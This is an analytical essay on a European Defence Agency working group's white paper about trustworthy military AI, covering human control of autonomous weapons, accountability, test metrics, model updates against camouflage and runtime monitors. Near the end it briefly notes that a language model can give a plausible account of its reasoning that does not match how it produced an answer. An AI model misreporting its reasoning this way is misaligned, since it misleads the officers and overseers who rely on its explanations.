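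Several writers think decisions made in advance can provide enough human control. Merel Ekelhof, whose work Schraagen discusses, observes that many people exercise control over an attack before anyone activates the weapon. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, explains how commanders build their judgment into testing, unit training and the limits of a mission. The legal chapter *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* likewise puts more weight on the stages before deployment and recommends "compliance by design".

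Heather Roff, quoted in Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, says control lies in "processes, rules and institutions". Roff fears that insisting on physical control favours older and more harmful weapons simply because a human pushes the button. In a later chapter on "bounded autonomy", Schraagen (2024) argues that every system's autonomy has limits, and that these limits make meaningful human control possible. Van Diggelen and three co-authors respond to the complaint that meaningful human control is too vague to use by offering methods for analysing, designing and evaluating systems with it in mind.

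These replies are convincing when the limits are tight. A drone that can attack only one confirmed vehicle, within two minutes and one square kilometre, and otherwise destroys itself, carries out a human decision much as a shell does. But doctrine and rules of engagement, which bind soldiers, restrain a drone only if engineers build them in. The group's case study includes no such limits on time or area.

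Governments have not agreed on what human control of weapons requires. The term "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus ends there, because even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Human Rights Watch finds unclear.

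In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but no such treaty is in force. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. A European ministry that wants to require meaningful human control in a contract still has to write its own definition.

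### Who answers when a system fails

The white paper lists responsibility and accountability as separate properties. It defines responsibility as an "obligation to act and take decisions to achieve required outcomes", and accountability as being "answerable for actions, decisions and performance". A drone operator, for example, is responsible for checking the target before an attack and accountable for her choice afterwards. Responsibility and accountability can also belong to different people, as when a commander answers for a subordinate's mistake. Listing them as properties of an AI system is strange, though, because only people and organisations can answer for what a drone does, even if the drone can record it.

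In a passage on the rule of law, the European Defence Agency group wants an unequivocal link between each system and one designated person, organisation or government body that is fully accountable, legally and ethically, for what the system does. Elsewhere the group seems to have several parties in mind. It asks for clarity about who is accountable at every stage of an operation and at every level, from international to individual, and its list of roles separates the military customer's technical responsibility from its legal responsibility.

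When risk formally passes from the supplier to the state, the military takes on more of the burden, although the supplier may still know best how its model behaves. The group's definition of an operator then shifts much of that burden to individual operators, who must ensure that the system performs as intended, intervene to prevent harm, watch for ethical problems, manage security risks and ensure compliance with regulations. These duties are demanding for a soldier who is wearing video goggles and under attack from enemy drones.

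The group wants a "just culture", familiar from aviation, to protect soldiers who make honest mistakes, but not those who commit malpractice. Organisations with such a culture treat honest mistakes fairly so that people report them and others can learn from them. The group expects operators to make better and faster decisions if they do not fear unjust treatment. It also describes an operator whose drone has killed her own troops as a possible "2nd victim", who may spend the rest of her life feeling profoundly responsible. It thinks support for her should rest on the defence force's collective responsibility.

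This is humane and probably good for safety, but the group does not explain how to distinguish error from malpractice. Switching on the autonomous mode in thick dust could be either, depending on what the operator had learned in training.

Suppose the drone lost the carrier in the dust and hit an ambulance. The supplier has handed over the risk, and the operator followed her training, so just culture protects her. If the state is the designated party, the transfer of risk and just culture are compatible, because the state answers for the harm and treats its own soldier fairly. Dstl's *Principles into Practice*, a discussion tool for British defence projects, similarly rejects the idea that a device between a person and an effect creates an accountability gap.

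If the ministry has "full" accountability, it is unclear what a commander who ordered autonomous attacks beside a hospital, or an engineer who hid a known fault, would be accountable for. Individuals remain liable for war crimes whatever a contract says about risk. It would be better to hold the state accountable for the harm and each person accountable for their own decisions.

Investigators would also need evidence, but an attack drone usually destroys itself on impact, along with anything it recorded after the link failed. In the case study, the only remaining view comes from the drone overhead, which can show what happened but not why. Without better records, investigators may be unable to tell an operator's mistake from a software fault, so they may be unable to decide who deserves protection or blame.

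### To whom they answer

The white paper's definition of accountability does not specify to whom anyone is answerable, and its terms for the people a system affects add to the problem. It defines an "AI subject" as any organisation or entity on which an AI system has an impact, and divides these subjects into allied, neutral and opponent. It describes neutral subjects as those who "focus on advancing AI technologies for general purposes", which would fit a university laboratory. But in the case-study annex, the neutral subjects are civilians around the target, the environment and future generations.

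The annex's usage fits the general definition better, so the mistake is probably in the main text. An assessor relying on the main text might consult a software company and conclude that the neutral parties had been consulted, whereas the annex would require someone to speak for the civilians. Neither text accounts for the soldiers inside the personnel carrier, whom the attack affects most but who are missing from the case study's list of stakeholders.

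Soldiers normally answer to their commanders, and ministries to parliaments and courts. *l/legal War* (Suchman, 2025) extends the debate about meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, which brings in the citizens in whose name an army fights. The working group mentions further research on the subject as a way of "reassuring the public", which is a more modest aim than being accountable to them. Civilians near a target have an even stronger claim to an account, but they are outside the chain of command and often cannot vote in the country that attacked them. After an attack, an army could at least tell them whether an autonomous weapon was involved and which office authorised its use.

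## Testing, robustness and assurance in use

A ministry that buys an AI system must decide which faults to accept, often before it sees the finished product. The European Defence Agency working group proposes a process for this. The ministry first writes the properties it wants, such as robustness or explainability, into the technical specification. Before the critical design review, the meeting at which a customer approves a detailed design, engineers and military staff list what could go wrong and how it would affect operations. They link each risk to one or more of the group's 45 properties, choose metrics and build countermeasures into the design. During acceptance trials, testers use the same metrics to check whether the countermeasures work. Stakeholders then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

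The order is sensible, because adding a sensor or a backup computer to a design costs much less than adding one to a finished aircraft. The last step is the weak point, because the group does not specify which stakeholder can refuse the residual risk or how much risk is too much. The soldiers who will use the system and the company selling it may well disagree on this.

### From a risk to a number

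Data drift occurs when the world changes after training, so a model's input no longer resembles the data it learned from. According to the European Defence Agency's risk annex, an affected system gradually starts to misidentify or overlook new objects. The annex recommends monitoring and retraining the model, and links data drift to explainability, maintainability, reliability and robustness.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) proposes five tests of reliability. Two measure a model's performance on data similar to the training data and on data that differ somewhat. The other three check whether the model detects data that differ a lot, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it withstands inputs manipulated to fool it. The tests are well suited to data drift, but the annex sets no pass marks for them. It takes them from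 "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability", an article by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank.

Suppose one supplier's detector finds 97% of missile launchers in familiar landscapes and 60% in unfamiliar ones, while a rival's finds 90% and 80%. Both sets of results are accurate, but which product a ministry should buy depends on where the army expects to fight and how much harm a missed launcher would do. The results could settle the choice only if the ministry had set a minimum for each test. The technical specification is the obvious place for these minimums, but the white paper gives no examples of them.

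Fourteen of the 45 properties have no metric, including recognition, predictability and autonomy. Availability has an exact metric, the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for an average of 90 hours before failing and takes an average of 10 hours to recover is available 90% of the time, even if its answers are wrong.

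Accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers, can mislead. If 10 out of 1,000 photographs show a launcher, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate. The European Defence Agency annex warns of this and recommends the F1 score for rare objects. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P is the share of alarms that are genuine and R is the share of launchers found. That model would score zero. But F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed launchers, and a pilot would much rather have a false alarm than a missed launcher.

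The annex takes its transparency score from a software company's blog and its definition of quality from an OECD handbook on education statistics, which are odd sources to rely on when buying weapons. The group does list the difficulty of defining meaningful metrics as a separate risk in the risk annex. Loose metrics make a system unsafe and overly strict ones make it inefficient, so the group advises adapting them to the context. For example, misreading one frame of a video matters less than misreading the only photograph.

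### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Several of the properties sound alike, and the group's definitions distinguish them partly by using the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which developers intend an AI component to work.

| Property | Definition, in short | What it means for a launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model correctness | Keeps up its performance in all normal conditions within the ODD | It finds launchers in sunshine and in rain, if the ODD includes both |
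| Generalisation | Gives accurate outputs for inputs it did not see in training | It finds a launcher in a valley that was not in its training data |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance "under any circumstances" | It still finds launchers when the lens is dirty or the enemy has hung up nets |
| Reliability | Behaves as intended, consistently and correctly, in operation | It is as dependable on the fiftieth flight as on the first |
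| Resilience | Recovers quickly after an incident | It is working again ten seconds after the onboard computer crashes |

A detector that restarts in ten seconds but cannot see a launcher under a net is resilient but not robust. Robustness is the hardest of the five to put in a contract, because no system works in all circumstances. In the white paper's main list, a bracketed note narrows the term to "local robustness", which normally concerns small changes to an input. Covering a launcher with branches is a large change, so a supplier could meet the narrow definition and fail the broad one.

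### Verifying the model twice

Engineers often develop software according to a V-model, working down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The group recommends a W-shaped lifecycle, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers define the ODD, collect data, train the model and verify it, working on a computing cluster or in the cloud. In the second, they install the model on the hardware that will run it, such as an aircraft's onboard computer, and verify it again. Both times they test the model together with the software that prepares its input and processes its output.

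The second round of testing is necessary because engineers may change the model to fit it into a small computer. They may remove connections that contribute little or store its numbers less precisely. A launcher that the original model only just recognised may then no longer trigger an alarm. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* recommends running the original test data again on the final hardware, with extra tests of speed, memory and power use. Three of the paper's six authors belonged to the working group, so it is not independent support for the method.

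The last of the group's six testing phases is a "final validation" before deployment, which works best if the model and its surroundings change little afterwards.

### When the enemy changes the conditions

War often changes the conditions in which an AI system has to work, known as its operational design domain (ODD). An airliner's ODD is fairly stable because regulators control flight paths and announce changes in advance. In the white paper's military example, enemy soldiers cover their anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The model on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it misses the batteries in the morning. Engineers have to retrain it before the next mission.

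The group concludes from cases like this that development assurance, the evidence gathered before deployment, will cover less of what a system meets in use. It also concludes that models will need frequent updates, and that authorities will need what it calls incremental qualification, a way to approve updates without repeating the whole original process. Runtime assurance, meaning monitoring and fallback mechanisms that work while the system operates, will have to make up for some of the missing evidence.

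The white paper is right that enemies adapt, but equipment hidden under branches is a weak example of why systems need overnight updates. Such camouflage is old, and the risk annex already calls for varied data and tests on altered images, so a detector that fails on vegetation was poorly specified. An unforeseen type of decoy would be a better example.

Civilian and military conditions differ less sharply than the group suggests, because civilian systems also face surprises. Thales gives the example of delivery drones that encounter unexpected construction sites. But an enemy deliberately looks for whatever the model handles worst, so average performance in past tests is a poor guide to performance against that enemy.

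The European Defence Agency's *Test, Validation, and Verification* gives a different reason why testers can no longer cover every scenario: autonomous systems "adapt and learn with each interaction". This reason does not apply to the battery detector, which changes only when engineers retrain it.

An ODD is the developer's statement of where a system should work, so the enemy can change the battlefield but not the ODD. If the battlefield is now outside the ODD, one reasonable response is to stop relying on the detector until someone has retested it. The group writes that military systems must be able to "adapt their ODD", which makes the quick update sound like the only option.

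### Approving an update by morning

The army has to notice the camouflage before anyone can update the model. The model gives no warning when it misses a camouflaged battery, so the army has to find out from another sensor, an analyst or the loss of an aircraft. Engineers then need labelled images. The white paper acknowledges that military data are scarce and recommends synthetic images and models that can learn from few examples.

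A handful of pictures may be far too few to test a model, even if they are enough to train it. Suppose the engineers set aside 20 pictures of camouflaged batteries and the updated model recognises all of them. Its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because a model with that rate would recognise all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than one battery in 200, testers would need about 600 pictures without a single miss. These calculations assume a random sample, which pictures of a few batteries from one night are not. Retraining can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, so the engineers have to repeat the old tests, though a computer can run them overnight.

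The group admits that new approaches "need to be invented". Thales also considers it infeasible to repeat the whole W-shaped process for every update, and wants industry to research alternatives with the approval authorities. Neither paper contains a worked-out method. The white paper recommends testing in controlled environments before "gradual integration into live missions", which is hard to do in a single night. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), an American systems-engineering report, also calls for new test regimes "both in scope and timing".

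Authorities could keep some of the rigour by approving the update procedure in peacetime. They could settle in advance which parts of a model may change, which tests it must pass again and when to return to the previous version. If the evidence for an update was thin, the pilot could use the updated model as a second opinion alongside the old one. This would stop people from lowering the standard under wartime pressure, though it would not produce 600 pictures.

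The group wants authorities to formalise a trade-off between the safety of "the system and its users" and the aims of the war. This leaves out civilians, who may be endangered if a model hastily retrained to detect launchers under branches starts to mistake farm machinery parked under trees for launchers.

### Whether to trust the monitor

Some runtime assurance mechanisms are simple. A watchdog timer restarts a computer that has stopped responding, and an assertion check can block a command that exceeds set limits. Engineers can verify them by ordinary methods because they know exactly what each one should do.

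It is much harder to monitor whether a model interprets images correctly. One approach is to use a second tool, often a learned model, to check whether an image resembles the training data. The European Defence Agency annex requires such a tool to give familiar data a high probability and unfamiliar data a low one, but leaves the exact settings to each project. Camouflage is a hard case because a battery under branches looks like woodland, and the training data probably contained plenty of woodland. The monitor might therefore find nothing unusual in an image that the detector gets wrong.

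Even a good monitor needs a safe fallback. A delivery drone can land, but in a fighter near a missile battery, the monitor can at best warn the pilot that the detector is no longer dependable. The monitor also needs its own development assurance, so some of the testing moves to another component rather than disappearing. Simple monitors deserve trust as a way to limit the harm a system can do, but they don't replace evidence that a detector can find what it is meant to detect.

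### Pink tanks

One passage in the white paper, in section 8.4.4, conflicts with all this. The group accepts that people will never stop inventing ways to deceive AI, such as painting tanks pink, but calls this "a very remote concern". It says that AI still lacks basic abilities, such as driving across country without satellite navigation, and that developers should build these first, through massive testing on shared open-source platforms.

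This is defensible as advice on research priorities, since a vehicle that cannot yet drive reliably will fail without being deceived. But it does not fit the fighter example, in which the AI is already in service and camouflage defeats it overnight, or the risk annex, which treats manipulated inputs as a serious danger in military applications. The contradiction may be another result of the separate drafting. Shared open-source platforms would also give the enemy a copy to practise on. It seems better to test for deception early, because the results affect the choice of sensors. A thermal camera, for example, may pick up a warm engine behind branches, but is expensive to add late.

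### AI support for command decisions

The working group also has a five-step method for judging whether a use of AI is worthwhile. Assessors list characteristics that could reveal an impact, select the relevant ones, describe how people will use the system, apply the characteristics, and decide whether the opportunities justify the risks. The group supplies 31 characteristics for the first step, in addition to its 45 properties and 18 human-factors requirements.

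The main text applies the method to UC01, a system that supports commanders when several threats approach at different speeds. It combines data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, picks out enemy forces and helps choose a weapon against each threat. The analysis identifies 11 opportunities, including speed, accuracy and better coordination between armies. It also identifies two neutral effects and eight risks, including cost, unreliability and advice that operators cannot understand.

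Classifying the effects as "neutral" looks like a mistake, because the method reserves that label for cases with no perceptible gain. The group describes both an opportunity, that AI could improve the assessment of both sides' intentions, and a risk, that a breach of the system could compromise the mission.

The fifth step is missing from both the main text, which stops after the codes, and the European Defence Agency annex of use cases, which repeats the analysis almost word for word without a verdict. The codes have no weights, so subtracting eight from 11 would not produce a verdict.

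More seriously, the analysis of UC01 leaves out the codes for "human lives preservation" and ethics, although the group tells assessors that human life and safety normally come before cost and operations. UC01's list of stakeholders also omits the people the weapons might hit, whom the group does include in UC02, where a network of sensors partly fails. Every effect coded in UC02 is a risk, and one of them is loss of life. A verdict on UC01 would have to consider how often failures like the one in UC02 happen, and how much worse commanders then perform than if they had never relied on the system.

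The group's rule about equipment costs would not help much either, because it leaves out the value of what the equipment protects. Under the rule, the friendly equipment used must cost less than the enemy equipment destroyed, or else "the whole operation is illogical". Firing a €1 million missile at a €20,000 drone would therefore be illogical, even if the drone was heading for a power station.

A cautious ministry could reasonably introduce UC01 in two stages. It could start with data gathering and sorting, where staff can check the results against other sources, and add weapon suggestions only after trials have shown how the system fails.

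### Language models and unfinished standards

In recommendation 9.2.8, the European Defence Agency group calls for a standard framework for evaluating general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. The criteria would include accuracy, transparency, robustness and compliance with law and ethics. Assessors would also consider safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and human oversight. The group worries mainly about false information, unexplained advice and leaks of sensitive data.

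The list of topics is reasonable, but the white paper's testing methods do not transfer easily to language models. A battery detector has a definable operational design domain (ODD) and a correct answer for every photograph, whereas a language model accepts any question an officer can type, and two experienced planners may disagree about the right answer. Assessors would have to narrow the task first, for example to summarising reports from a fixed set of sources, and then count the facts the model invents or omits. They should also be wary of the model's explanations, because it can give a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match how it produced the answer.

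The existing standards are numerous but of limited help. According to the group, most work on standards for trustworthy AI is still restricted to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, which European and American engineers were finalising when the white paper appeared, is the closest to the W-shaped lifecycle. Its first issue covers only offline supervised learning, in which the model does not keep learning in service. That includes the battery detector but not the collision-avoidance system in the group's third use case, which learns by trial and error in a simulator. The group also found no standards for data scarcity or incremental qualification, two of its main concerns.

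The civilian timetable has also moved. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that manufacturers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The group expected these standards in late 2025 and feared that companies would have little time before August 2026, when it expected enforcement to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that sell to both civilian and defence markets have more time, but a ministry that hoped to borrow from established civilian practice may have to wait longer.

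### Where to test

The white paper recommends compiling a list of test centres that can handle AI, and points to the agency's network of "more than 300 military test centres". This seems to overstate the network. In the agency's April 2025 factsheet, *Defence Test & Evaluation Fit for the Future*, the figure refers to "organisations and capabilities", and the network also includes some non-governmental bodies. The factsheet does not mention AI, but summarises a testing strategy for 2025 to 2035 that aims to harmonise procedures and help countries test emerging technologies.

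The agency has since given the subject more attention. The European Defence Agency's *Test & Evaluation Community Days* (2026) announced a conference on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, to be held in Kiel from 29 September to 1 October 2026. Capacity is a problem, however. The agency's *5th Test and Evaluation Community Days Conference* notes that the workload of European test centres has grown significantly in two years, and a December 2025 agency briefing says that fragmented regulations limit access to testing. A squadron that needs an approved model by morning cannot wait for a slot at a test range in another country. It would have to run most of its tests on computers at its own base, using data and pass marks the authorities had agreed on well in advance.
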